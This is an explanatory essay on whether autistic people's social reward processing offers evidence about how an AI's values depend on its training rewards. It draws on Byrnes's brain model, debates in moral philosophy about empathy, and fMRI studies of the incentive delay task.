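# What autism can and cannot show about the values of artificial minds

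## Autism, reward and values: the background

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, want to know how far a mind's values depend on the rewards that trained it. Values here means what a mind cares about and acts on across situations. Nobody can test this by raising a child with a different set of innate rewards. Some writers see autistic people as the nearest thing to such an experiment because, according to the social motivation hypothesis, they find social events less rewarding from early life. If people with unusual social rewards end up with ordinary human values, the question is whether that is evidence about the values of an AI whose rewards are stranger still.

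*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, proposes inferring the brain's reward functions from behaviour, brain structure and neural recordings. Engineers could then build the useful ones into AI systems and leave out whatever drives aggression or power-seeking. The proposal does not require an exact copy, but how rough a copy could safely be depends on how closely values follow reward. There is much more room for error if people reach much the same values from rather different rewards than if small differences in reward lead to large differences in values.

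### What autism is

Autism, or autism spectrum disorder, is a condition of brain development that clinicians diagnose from behaviour. They rely mainly on what parents or carers tell them about a child's development and on their own observations. The criteria in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, fall into two domains. The first, social communication and interaction, requires persistent "deficits" in all three of these areas: back-and-forth social exchange, nonverbal communication such as eye contact and gesture, and making, keeping and understanding relationships. The second, restricted and repetitive behaviour, requires at least two of four features: repetitive movements or speech, insistence on sameness, unusually intense interests, and unusual reactions to sensations such as sound or touch. Eleven combinations satisfy this second requirement, and two children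 can both meet it without sharing any of the four features.

These criteria do not directly mention reward or values. The closest item is "absence of interest in peers", at the far end of the range of difficulties with relationships. A child who is very interested in other children can still meet this criterion by having trouble adjusting to different social settings. So a diagnosis does not establish that someone finds people unrewarding, and that hypothesis needs its own evidence.

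People diagnosed with autism vary widely. Some live independently and others need care all their lives, according to WHO's *Autism* (2025), and their intellectual functioning ranges from profound impairment to superior levels. Some of this breadth dates from 2013, when the American Psychiatric Association merged several older diagnoses, including Asperger's, into one. Some clinicians and families now want a separate category of "profound autism" for people who need constant care. According to The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026), the CDC's latest estimate is that nearly 17% of autistic 8-year-olds in the United States have profound autism, down from 27% in its 2023 estimate. Much of the change may come from the definition, which now requires both everyday functioning far below the child's age and either an IQ under 50 or little or no speech.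 Dena Gassner, an autistic researcher at Drexel University, said in a 2026 Newsday report that the label could be stigmatizing and that the real problem is a lack of services for the whole spectrum.

Estimates of how common autism is vary considerably with who is counting and where. WHO's worldwide estimate for 2021 is about 1 person in 127, though the rate in many poorer countries is unknown. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children*, searched health and school records at 16 US sites and found 8,854 autistic children among about 275,000 8-year-olds in 2022, or 1 in 31. The rate ranged from 9.7 per 1,000 in Laredo, Texas, to 53.1 per 1,000 at the California site, probably more because of differences in identification than differences in the children. Of the autistic children with information on cognitive ability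 in their records, 39.6% had an intellectual disability.

The same US monitoring network had found a rate of 1 in 150 in 2000. Better detection seems to explain most of the rise. *Rising Prevalence of Autism Linked to Detection, Not True Epidemic* (2026), in Psychiatric News, reports a *JAMA Pediatrics* study that found the cumulative incidence of autism stayed stable across 12 consecutive birth cohorts. The "autistic group" in a reward study from the 1990s may therefore be a rather different set of people from the one in a study from the 2020s.

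Autism and ADHD are forms of neurodivergence, which means having a mind that develops or works differently from what is typical. It is not a medical term. Connecticut Public's *How 'neurodivergent' became a word for many types of minds* (2025) credits the activist Kassiane Asasumasu with coining "neurodivergent". Asasumasu began using the word online in the late 1990s because "neurodiversity" had come to stand for autism alone. It now covers conditions present from birth as well as the effects of head injuries and long COVID.

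The term "neurodivergence" also appears in writing about AI, where it can mislead. In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) define "agentic neurodivergence" as competing AIs whose goals are unrelated or only partly overlap. They argue that fully aligning AI with human values is mathematically impossible, and that a varied population of AIs would at least stop any single one from dominating. To explore this, they had chatbots debate ethical questions while a human or another model tried to change their opinions. They use "neurodivergence" as a metaphor, and the debates provide no evidence about how reward shapes values in neurodivergent people.

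### Reward, innate drives and values

The question requires distinguishing reward functions, innate drives and values, because everyday talk of what people "want" covers all three. A reward function is the rule that scores what happens to a learner as good or bad and so shapes what it learns to do. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning by trial and error, the rule gives a number *r* at each step. The learner adjusts its behaviour to raise the total it can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less: *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. An innate drive is a reward signal that the genome builds in, such as one that makes pain bad or company pleasant. Values are what the learner ends up caring about.

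A child who comes to value honesty starts with innate drives, some of which respond to other people. The child has no concept of honesty at birth, and no gene encodes it. At four, for example, the child might break a cup and blame the cat. A parent sees through the story and looks hurt, and the child feels bad. Another time the child owns up and gets a hug. The hurt look is a social punishment and the hug is a social reward, because both come from other people. After hundreds of such episodes, and with some help from stories and playground quarrels, the child has a concept of honesty and a liking for it. Years later the same person hands back a stranger's extra change, even though nobody would have noticed and no hug is expected. The value now guides behaviour in situations that the original rewards never covered.

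A child who cared little for hugs might come to honesty by another route, because lies are tiresome to keep track of or because characters in stories admire people who tell the truth. A major question for the evidence from autism is whether such routes lead to the same value, or only to similar behaviour while somebody is watching.

### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has an influential account of how innate drives give rise to learned values. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two subsystems* (2026), the latest revision of a chapter in an online series, divides the brain into two parts. Byrnes argues that more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless to a newborn and become useful through experience. He calls this part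 the Learning Subsystem. The rest, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. The genome specifies its circuits, which do particular jobs such as raising goosebumps in the cold or producing hunger when the body is short of food. Byrnes locates the innate drives in the Steering Subsystem, which also sends the Learning Subsystem its reward signals.

In this view, a squirrel's cortex and a human's run roughly similar learning algorithms, and the two animals turn out differently in large part because their brainstems reward different things. In Byrnes's simplified example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards high social status. Similarly, the same machine learning algorithm will learn chess or Go, depending on the reward signal and the data it receives.

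The account must then explain how a reward can attach to something like honesty. The Steering Subsystem has no access to abstract concepts, and the genome cannot wire a reward directly to the neurons that represent honesty, because each brain determines through learning which neurons those will be. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that small learned predictors between the two subsystems solve this problem. In his example, an innate circuit in the brainstem detects a skittering spider and triggers a jolt of arousal. A predictor receives signals from the cortex and learns which patterns of activity precede the jolt. Soon the word "spider", or the thought of a certain corner of the basement, is enough to make the predictor fire, which can itself trigger the arousal. Byrnes thinks that social feelings work in a similar way, with innate reactions to faces and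 voices becoming attached to thoughts about people who are not in the room.

Byrnes argues that compassion, friendship and the sense of fairness come from these social instincts. He also makes the stronger claim that any wish to behave ethically must ultimately rest on something a person finds motivating in itself, and that the social instincts supply it. In his view, an agent without such a drive could understand ethics well and might behave ethically to win allies, but would have no reason to care about ethics itself. His main human example is the "high-functioning sociopath", who can correctly answer questions about honour and justice but is unmoved by either.

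Byrnes's chapter mentions autistic people to make a different point, that general intelligence does not require the usual set of social instincts. He lists them, along with people with schizophrenia and others, as people who have general intelligence but whose social instincts differ from the usual. He draws no conclusion there about what autistic people value. But if social instincts underlie ethical motivation, and autistic people's social instincts are different, one might expect their values to differ too, and researchers can look for such a difference.

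It is less clear how large a difference to expect. Byrnes suspects that all these groups have the same kind of underlying circuits, with individual drives turned up or down, sometimes so far down that they are effectively absent. An AI developer is not limited to such adjustments. Byrnes gives the example of a reward for increasing a bank balance, which is unlike anything in an animal's brainstem. If he is right about the circuits, autism changes the settings of a human reward function, while an AI could have a different function altogether.

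The broad division into two subsystems has better support than the details. Byrnes considers the background picture "rock-solid" but calls the specific circuits he proposes for social instincts new and speculative. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the theory as "far from validated in its details", but cites a 2023 study in *Nature* which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had packed those regions with special-purpose circuits. The finding doesn't establish how closely human values depend on those circuits, and a reader can accept the two subsystems while thinking that culture mostly determines how rewards become values.

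Byrnes built the model with a future AI in mind, one that would learn much as a brain does. When a commenter asked whether the helpfulness of current language models was evidence about it, he replied that they are too different from brain-like AI to be relevant.

### How language models are trained, and where reward enters

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, that is about 1.4 if *p* was 0.25 and about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9. The training program then shifts all the numbers slightly to lower the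 average penalty, and repeats this many times. The penalty steers learning, as a reward does, but it measures only how well the predictions match the text, so a passage in which someone lies counts as much as one in which someone tells the truth. Still, to predict human writing well, a model has to learn a great deal about what people admire, resent and forgive.

Reward in the usual sense enters with post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers commonly train the model on examples of good answers first, then use reinforcement learning. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give answers A and B scores *r*A and *r*B such that the probability of a person preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). Those scores become the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and programming,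 an automatic check of the result can supply the reward. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has also used Constitutional AI. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes this as a method in which people write a small set of principles and the model's own evaluations guide the rest of the learning. All these rewards act on a network that has already learned from text how people talk about right and wrong, whereas in Byrnes's account of the brain, innate rewards operate from birth. A rater's approval is the closest of these training rewards to a social reward, and the model receives it as a number.

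## Stating the argument from autism to AI values

At least three arguments use autistic people as evidence about AI, and they reach different conclusions. The first is that human values survive changes in reward, so an AI with unusual rewards might still share those values. The second is that values depend on reward, so such an AI would have unusual values too. The third is about ability, and its conclusion is that a capable AI could lack social drives altogether.

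### The three arguments

The robustness argument runs as follows:

1. Autistic people's social rewards differ from other people's from early life.
2. Autistic people nevertheless end up with much the same values as everyone else.
3. So human values do not depend closely on social reward.
4. So an AI whose rewards differ from ours could also end up with values like ours.

The third step follows only if nothing else made the children's values match. Autistic children hear the same stories as their classmates and mostly live under the same rules, which might be enough to give them the same values. The size of the difference in pleasure matters too. Suppose a hug gives one child half the pleasure it gives another. Over a childhood, both still get thousands of lessons that owning up turns out well, and they may come to value honesty equally. We could infer little from this about a child on whom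 hugs had no effect.

The dependence argument has the same first premise:

1. Autistic people's social rewards differ from other people's from early life.
2. Autistic people's values also differ, and they differ just where the rewards do.
3. So the difference in reward causes the difference in values.
4. An AI with no social reward would be further from the usual human case than autistic people are.
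5. So its values would differ more.

The word "just" is important because a broad difference across all values could have many causes other than reward, such as years of bullying. If autistic people enjoyed praise less and cared less about their reputation, but felt as strongly as anyone about cruelty, the pattern would point to reward as the cause. The last step also assumes that the trend continues well beyond the observed range.

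The separability argument makes no claim about whether autistic people's values are usual or unusual:

1. The strength of people's social drives varies widely.
2. Competence does not vary with it, since some people with very weak or unusual social drives are highly capable.
3. So competence does not require the usual social drives.
4. So a capable AI need not have them.

Robustness and dependence cannot both be true of the same value, though one could be true of honesty and the other of the enjoyment of company. Separability is compatible with either. An AI that is competent without social drives could still acquire humanlike values in some other way, or it could care about nothing that people care about.

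None of the three is a proof. How strongly an observation supports one hypothesis over another depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose, using invented numbers, that autistic and non-autistic people would value honesty equally with probability 0.9 if values came mostly from culture, and with probability 0.6 if values followed reward closely, because the difference in reward is modest. The ratio is 1.5, so someone who began with even odds should put 60% on culture after observing the match. If close dependence on reward made the match very unlikely, say 0.1, the ratio would be 9 and the same person should put 90% on culture. Much of the disagreement about autism and AI is in effect about how likely the match would be if values followed reward closely.

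### Byrnes and Cannell on where values come from

Byrnes makes the separability argument briefly in his chapter, and he also made it in an online exchange with Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain. Cannell had denied that human values differ greatly from those of a practical, general-purpose learning agent. Byrnes replied that an AI could invent a better solar cell without any desire for revenge or sense of fairness. As evidence, he compared neurotypical people, sociopaths and autistic people. In his view, their social drives vary hugely in strength, yet people in all three groups can be clever and achieve difficult goals.

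This argument needs only some capable people in each group, so the high rate of intellectual disability among autistic people does not count against it. Sociopaths are a harder case. Philosophers more often write about psychopaths, whom clinicians identify using the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist. *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (Bollard, 2013) describes psychopaths as impulsive and unable to set realistic goals or stick to them. That looks like a loss of competence accompanying a loss of social drives. Byrnes attributes it to the way sociopathy arises in human brains. He thinks unusually low bodily arousal leaves sociopaths bored and looking for thrills, and he draws no larger lesson from it. He may well be right, but his explanation is a conjecture, and without something like it sociopaths are poor evidence for separability.

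The conclusion about AI also requires that a mind can be competent with no social drives. If these groups have the usual circuits at unusual settings, as Byrnes suspects, the comparison shows only that people can be competent with weak ones. And all of these capable people grew up among others with ordinary social drives, who taught them to talk and read.

Cannell did not dispute the comparison. He accepted that an AI could be competent without circuits for anger or altruism, though he thought developers would want to include something like altruism. He disagreed with Byrnes about how much the genome specifies. Cannell sees curiosity and "empowerment", a general drive to gain control over one's future, as the main human drives. He adds a fairly small set of innate emotions and a capacity for empathy that is partly innate and partly learned. On his account, the drive for empowerment turns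 into status-seeking in a society, and revenge is planning while angry. Byrnes objected that people pursue revenge even when it wrecks everything else they want, which suggests that they want it for its own sake. Byrnes had also offered the wish to stay alive as a possible innate drive, but he accepted Cannell's point that babies have no concept of death and must learn to avoid it.

Cannell and Byrnes partly meant different things by "values." Cannell meant long-term goals, such as saving the world or doing God's work, and he argued that people learn these almost entirely from their culture. On his view, a mind with truly alien values would need an alien cultural history. Byrnes called these "explicit goals" and was more interested in the feelings underneath them, such as guilt and affection. A person's values include some of each, and two people can want to end poverty while only one of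 them feels bad about walking past a beggar. Evidence about one kind of value may therefore not settle the other.

If Cannell is right, autistic people should have largely the same long-term goals as the non-autistic people around them, because both groups learned their goals from the same culture. The second premise of the robustness argument would then be true, but the argument would give a reason to expect humanlike goals only from an AI that had absorbed human culture.

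### Sympathy reward and approval reward

Byrnes has since divided up the broad term "social reward". His *Social drives 1* (2025) starts from a single circuit that he hypothesises in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person feels like a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
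|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval reward: their admiration feels good and their blame feels bad |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation reward: picking a fight with them feels good |

These names refer to clusters of situations in which the circuit sends out reward, and all four could come from the same neurons. A thought can be enough to trigger the circuit, as with the spider in the basement. For example, a person might realise an hour later that someone's confusing remark was a compliment.

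Byrnes thinks sympathy reward and approval reward are probably the two most important innate drives behind moral reasoning, because they make some principles seem appealing and others repugnant. The two drives can conflict. For example, sympathy reward gives people some motive to slip a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes, but approval reward gives them a motive not to, which is usually stronger.

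In the argument from autism, "reward differs" could therefore mean several things. Someone with weak approval reward and ordinary sympathy reward might ignore fashion and gossip but lie awake over a famine, while someone with the opposite pattern might be charming but unkind. Byrnes says that people vary in how strongly they feel sympathy reward, but he gives no measurements, and a study that finds less interest in smiling faces does not show which of these rewards is weaker.

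Outward behaviour can also mislead. Since a friend's suffering is unpleasant to watch, sympathy reward motivates people to help, but also to look away or persuade themselves that the friend is fine. A person who leaves the room when somebody cries may do so because they feel too much. Byrnes has speculated, with low confidence, that autism can arise when other people's attention sets off an overwhelming reaction, and that avoiding eye contact is a way of coping. If so, autistic people's social rewards differ, but not in the way the social motivation hypothesis describes.

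Byrnes's account also limits how robust a value could be. He holds that the brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward. The adult who hands back a stranger's extra change is still rewarded for it, perhaps by imagining what a friend would think. On this view, a value could survive a weaker reward that still favoured the same things, but it would fade if the reward disappeared. Byrnes could therefore accept that autistic people share the usual values and still expect an AI without social rewards to lack them.

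### The same inference in moral philosophy

Philosophers had already drawn a similar inference, with empathy in place of social reward. The background is an old dispute about what makes someone a moral agent, meaning someone who can act from moral concern and be held responsible for what they do. David Hume held that morality rests on sympathy, by which he meant something close to empathy. Immanuel Kant thought it rests on reason, and that people act morally when they follow principles everyone could follow and do so out of respect for duty.

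Kennett (2002), in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, argued that autistic people support Kant. As Bollard reconstructs the argument, it goes like this:

1. Psychopaths are amoral, and a common explanation is that they lack empathy.
2. Autistic people also lack empathy.
3. Autistic people are not amoral.
4. So a lack of empathy cannot explain why psychopaths are amoral, and moral agency does not require empathy.

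This argument has the same form as the robustness argument, but a different ingredient is missing and psychopaths serve as a comparison group. Kennett thought autistic people have a "reverence for reason" that psychopaths lack, meaning a concern to do the right thing whatever it turns out to be.

One of Kennett's examples comes from Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer who described meeting someone in hysterical grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that doing something would be better than doing nothing, but did not know what to do, and eventually worked out that the person needed to be touched. Another is Temple Grandin, an autistic scientist who built a mental library of "videotapes" of how people behave and replayed them to predict what others would do. Both were trying hard to get right what most people do without thinking. Kennett also mentions a teenager who loved the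 piano and proposed a constitutional amendment to put one, in tune, in every home. Jefferson and Sifferd (2022), in *Practical Wisdom and the Value of Cognitive Diversity*, describe this as a kind thought that misses what would benefit other people.

Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith turned the problem into a puzzle of four lines that cannot all be true, which Driver (2010), in *Caring and Empathy*, sets out along with the various replies. In slightly different words:

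- (a) Morality has no source except empathy.
- (b) So people without empathy should have no morality.
- (c) Autistic people lack empathy.
- (d) Autistic people have a sense of morality.

Kennett keeps the last two lines and rejects (a). Victoria McGeer rejects both (a) and (b), but she denies that this helps Kant. According to Miller's review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 3*, the 2008 collection that contains her paper, McGeer thinks that autistic people follow moral rules because they have a strong desire for order. That desire is a feeling, though it is not empathy, so moral motivation still comes from feelings, as Hume said. McGeer suggests that three kinds of concern underlie moral agency: compassion for others, concern with social position and structure, and concern with "cosmic" structure, or one's place in the larger order of things. People can be moral agents in different ways depending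 on how these concerns develop.

If McGeer's reply is right, a mind with little empathy can still be moral because some other innate drive takes over. That is too weak for the robustness argument, because an AI would need a suitable substitute for empathy. The AI might also apply its rules in ways that people dislike. McGeer gives the example of a young autistic man who was asked about an unemployed mother stealing a little food for her children. He insisted that the police should arrest her because stealing is illegal.

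McGeer's critics doubted that the third kind of concern explains anything that other motives don't. Kennett answered that it might be Kant's rational disposition under another name, a wish to act in ways that one can understand. Heidi Maibom argued that concern with social structure would explain the love of order just as well. *Modern sentimentalism is generally ‘Kantian rationalism in sentimentalist clothes’* (Scholten van Aschat, 2025), a master's thesis on the dispute, reports Maibom's stronger objection that McGeer makes the morality of an action depend on the agent's ability to see good ends as reasons, so her theory is really rationalist. The disagreement has proved hard to settle with cases, because a person may act the same way whether they keep a rule out of respect for it or out of a love of order.

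In *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, de Vignemont and Frith questioned the two claims about autistic people, (c) and (d), but not Hume's view. They pointed out that some autistic people may be able to empathise, which would make (c) false. On (d), they found it unclear whether autistic people distinguish breaches of morality, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. Experiments on moral judgement can test this. They also proposed looking at a person's stance towards others. In an earlier paper, *Egocentrism, allocentrism, and Asperger syndrome* (2005), they had contrasted an egocentric stance, in which I understand you in relation to myself, with an allocentric one, in which I understand you independently of me. They suggested there that the two stances are disconnected in people with Asperger's. Such a person might have firm views about how people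 in general should treat each other but fail to connect them with a particular friend.

Michael Slote, who defends a version of Hume's view, also attacked the lines about autistic people. Driver quotes his reply to Kennett that many autistic people have strong emotional bonds with animals, so they may have empathy. Slote thought that the people in Kennett's examples who do lack empathy seemed to act from a desire to fit in or to please, which is not moral motivation. In Byrnes's terms, that would mean their approval reward was working. Driver gives up (a) and argues that Hume's followers don't need it. On her view, an agent has to care about others and be able to reflect on that caring and endorse or correct it, but doesn't have to catch other people's emotions. A doctor sorting the wounded after a disaster has to suppress such contagion to be useful. She thinks autistic people care in the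 required sense but have trouble finding out what others want.

### What the comparison with psychopaths shows

Kennett's argument depends on autistic people and psychopaths lacking the same thing, which Bollard disputes. "Empathy" covers at least two abilities. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else thinks or feels, and affective empathy is responding to it with a fitting emotion. Blair (2005) reviewed the research, added motor empathy, and concluded that the three are partly separate systems in the brain. He found that autistic people have difficulties with cognitive and motor empathy, but the evidence for difficulties with affective empathy was less clear.

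Bollard cites two experiments for the claim that autistic people's affective empathy is largely intact. In one, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. The autistic children were less likely than the others to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough to notice, they reacted emotionally and offered comfort as often as the others. In the second, autistic people were worse than the comparison group at inferring mental states from photographs, but after the researchers told them the right answers, they reacted emotionally about as strongly as the comparison group. The hammer result is a little weaker than it looks, because the autistic children who noticed may have been the more socially responsive ones.

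Psychopaths seem to have the opposite pattern. Bollard describes a study in which 25 psychopaths did as well as 25 people of similar age and IQ at understanding stories about other people's mental states, though a study that small could easily fail to detect a moderate difference. In other studies, psychopaths had unusually weak bodily responses to distress in people's faces and voices. They apparently know that their victims are afraid but are not much moved by it.

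Kennett saw two groups without empathy, only one of them amoral, and inferred that moral concern does not need empathy. If Bollard is right, only the amoral group has weak affective empathy, which is what the dependence argument would predict. But the comparison is not a clean test of that argument either, because Hare's checklist counts both a lack of remorse and a lack of empathy as signs of psychopathy. Clinicians who use it are partly selecting people in whom the two go together.

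Bollard's distinction applies directly to learning. In the earlier example of the broken cup, a child who doesn't notice the parent's hurt look isn't punished by it, even if noticing it would have felt as bad as it does for anyone else. This child has an ordinary reward function but gets fewer social rewards and punishments because of a difference in perception. Autistic people could therefore receive different rewards from other people while having the same reward function. If so, autism would be some evidence about learning from sparse social feedback, but much weaker evidence about an AI whose reward function had no social part.

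Sinclair's story is ambiguous in the same way, because touching the grieving person does not show the motive behind it. Bollard offers three motives that would each explain it: a sense of duty, a wish to do what people normally do, and a wish to comfort someone whose tears were upsetting. The first would fit Kennett's view. The second sounds like approval reward and the third like sympathy reward, and in either case the usual social reward would be present.

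Some philosophers have drawn far harsher conclusions from the claim that autistic people lack empathy. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) criticises Deborah Barnbaum for placing autistic people outside the moral community, and also disputes Nathan Stout's milder view that they struggle with the finer points of moral judgement. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency*, another comparison with psychopaths, finds much evidence that many autistic people have moral understanding and that others are right to hold them accountable. Jefferson and Sifferd add that non-autistic people often misread autistic people too, which is known as the double empathy problem. This matters here because non-autistic observers made most of the judgements about what autistic people feel.

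Jefferson and Sifferd also show how hard it can be to say whether two people have the same values. They describe an autistic boy who is upset that his family enjoys chocolate containing palm oil, although palm oil farming destroys forests. His relatives may well agree that deforestation is bad but, unlike him, can put the thought aside while they eat. Their stated beliefs would then match his, but someone comparing their behaviour would find a difference, and might add that the boy is the one who acts on the shared value.

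### The checks, in order

The checks below start with the ones that most of the others depend on. The second, third and fourth are unnecessary for the separability argument because it includes no claim about values, but that argument requires separate evidence about competence.

1. Check whether social reward differs in autism, and if so which kind of reward and in which direction. Evidence that autistic people notice fewer social signals is not yet evidence that they enjoy them less. If reward doesn't differ, robustness and dependence both fail here.
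2. Check whether autistic people's values differ. A close match favours robustness, and a difference confined to the areas where reward differs favours dependence. What people do at some cost to themselves is better evidence than which answer they pick on a questionnaire.
3. Check how much of any match comes from shared culture. The more that culture alone would produce, the less the match reveals about reward.
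4. Check for compensatory learning, which means reaching the usual behaviour by another mental route, often with explicit rules and reasoning. Grandin's library is an example. Two people who behave alike may care about different things, or may have come to care about the same thing in different ways.
5. Check which autistic people the evidence describes. Kennett limited her argument to those whom clinicians then called "high-functioning", and an average over a mixed group can hide people who differ in opposite directions.
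6. Compare the results with what autistic people say about their own motives. Sinclair's reasons are not visible from outside, though people of every kind can be wrong about why they act.
7. Check whether the finding carries over to an AI with a different reward function. A human brain also keeps learning from its rewards for life, while an AI's training may stop before anyone uses it.

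## Checking whether social reward differs in autism

The robustness and dependence arguments both assume that autistic people's social rewards differ from early life. That assumption comes from the social motivation hypothesis, best known from *The Social Motivation Theory of Autism* by Chevallier, Kohls and colleagues (2012). They describe social motivation as a bias towards other people that leads most of us to notice people before other things, seek and enjoy company, and work to maintain relationships. They argue that all of this is weaker in autism, and that this weakness leads to trouble understanding people. On their account, an infant who finds faces less interesting looks at them less, gets less practice with them, and so becomes worse at working out what other people think. In an older theory, trouble understanding people comes first and causes the loss of interest.

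Most of their evidence comes from behaviour. Autistic children look more at the background of a photograph than at the friends chatting in it, and they respond less to praise. In one experiment, children rated a drawing by the experimenter, and the experimenter's presence had little influence on the autistic children's ratings. That result looks like weak approval reward in Byrnes's sense. But Chevallier and colleagues accept that most research measures social motivation only indirectly. A child who rarely looks at faces may find them dull or hard to look at, or may just be more interested in other things.

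The hypothesis is also narrower than its name suggests. Chevallier and colleagues think that attachment to parents is intact, because autistic children react to separation and reunion much as other children do. They think the desire for love and sex is intact too. In their view, the difference is in the drive to affiliate with people more generally, such as classmates and colleagues. In the earlier example of the broken cup, the hurt look and the hug both came from a parent. If attachment is intact, those lessons might work as well for an autistic child as for any other, and the difference in reward would matter mainly once the child began learning from other children.

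### Wanting, liking and learning

Researchers divide the response to a reward into wanting, liking and learning. Wanting is the pull of a reward that a person expects, liking is the pleasure of getting it, and learning is the change in what the person expects next time. A simple model from reinforcement learning connects them. Let *V* be the value that someone attaches to a cue, such as a friend walking into the room, and let *r* be how rewarding the outcome turns out to be. After each experience, *V* changes as follows:

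*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the person learns, and *r* − *V* is the prediction error, the difference between what the person got and what they expected. Roughly, *V* corresponds to wanting and *r* to liking.

Suppose that a smile is worth 1 to one child and 0.5 to another, and that both start from *V* = 0 with α = 0.2. After three smiles, *V* is 0.49 for the first child and 0.24 for the second, and with more experience they approach 1 and 0.5. Weaker liking therefore leads to weaker wanting. In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in autism spectrum disorders*, Baumeister, Moessnang and colleagues (2023) draw the same prediction from the social motivation hypothesis, that autistic people should want and like social rewards less but respond to other rewards, such as money, like anyone else.

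A third child finds a smile worth the full 1 but learns half as fast, with α at 0.1. After three smiles this child's *V* is 0.27, close to that of the child who likes smiles half as much. After thirty smiles the two values are 0.96 and 0.50. We therefore can't tell from a single measurement of wanting whether a child likes smiles less or learns more slowly.

### The incentive delay task

Pleasure is hard to observe from outside, so researchers have mostly turned to brain scans. The standard experiment is the incentive delay task. Delmonte, Balsters and colleagues (2012), in *Social and monetary reward processing in autism spectrum disorders*, used a social and a monetary version with 21 autistic and 21 non-autistic participants, all male, and Baumeister and colleagues adapted these for their much larger study. The participant lies in a scanner, and each trial goes like this:

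1. An arrow appears. If it points upwards, a fast response can win a reward. If it is horizontal, there is nothing to win.
2. The screen flashes, and the participant presses a button as quickly as possible.
3. If the arrow pointed upwards and the press was fast enough, a reward appears. In the monetary version it is a €2 or £2 coin, and in the social version it is a photograph of a smiling woman.
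4. After a slow press, or after any horizontal arrow, the participant sees a blurred picture instead.

Each version has 15 trials of each kind and takes five minutes. The scanner tracks oxygen in the blood, which rises where neurons are more active. To measure wanting, researchers subtract the response to the horizontal arrow from the response to the upward arrow. To measure liking, they subtract the response to the blurred picture on neutral trials from the response to the coin or the smile. They focus on the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that is active when people expect a reward.

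### What the scans found

The early studies had only 13 to 39 people in each group, and their results conflicted. Delmonte and colleagues, for example, found that an upper part of the striatum responded less in autistic participants when they received a social reward, but found no difference when participants anticipated social or non-social rewards. *Evaluation of the Social Motivation Hypothesis of Autism* (Clements, Zoltowski and colleagues, 2018) therefore pooled 13 studies, with 259 autistic and 246 non-autistic people. It reported effect sizes as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. In parts of the striatum and nearby regions, the autistic groups responded less to both social rewards (*d* = −0.25) and non-social ones (*d* = −0.22). They responded more to things connected with restricted interests, such as pictures of trains for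 someone who loves trains (*d* = 0.42, with a wide margin of error, from 0.07 to 0.78).

These averages combine anticipation and delivery. When Clements and colleagues separated the two phases, autistic participants responded less than others while expecting a social reward but more on receiving it. The pattern was reversed for non-social rewards. Taken at face value, the social results suggest that autistic people want smiles less but like them more, which the social motivation hypothesis does not predict. But only three of the studies allowed this separation for social rewards, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

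Baumeister and colleagues expected to find the same pattern but did not. They scanned 212 autistic and 181 non-autistic people, aged about 7 to 30, as part of a large European project. During anticipation, the autistic group had a weaker response in the ventral striatum (*d* = −0.39 on the left and −0.44 on the right). This was the difference for smiles and money combined, and its size did not depend significantly on which reward was on offer. During delivery, the autistic group had a slightly stronger response (*d* = 0.23 on both sides), but this difference was not significant after correction for two comparisons. It also disappeared when they left out the participants from either of two sites, or looked only at female or only at right-handed participants. The two groups were equally fast and accurate at pressing the button.

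| Response in the autistic group, compared with the non-autistic group | Clements and colleagues | Baumeister and colleagues (smiles and money analysed together) |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting a social reward | Weaker | Weaker |
| Expecting a non-social reward | Stronger | Weaker |
| Receiving a social reward | Stronger | No reliable difference |
| Receiving a non-social reward | Weaker | No reliable difference |

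The two analyses agree only that autistic people respond less, on average, while expecting a social reward. Baumeister and colleagues conclude that wanting is weaker in autism whether or not the reward is social. They may rule out a specifically social difference slightly too quickly. Their sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect that accounted for about 1.1% of the relevant variation, but the interaction they measured with reward type accounted for about 0.7% on the left and 0.8% on the right. They probably would have detected a large extra difference for smiles, but they could have missed a small one.

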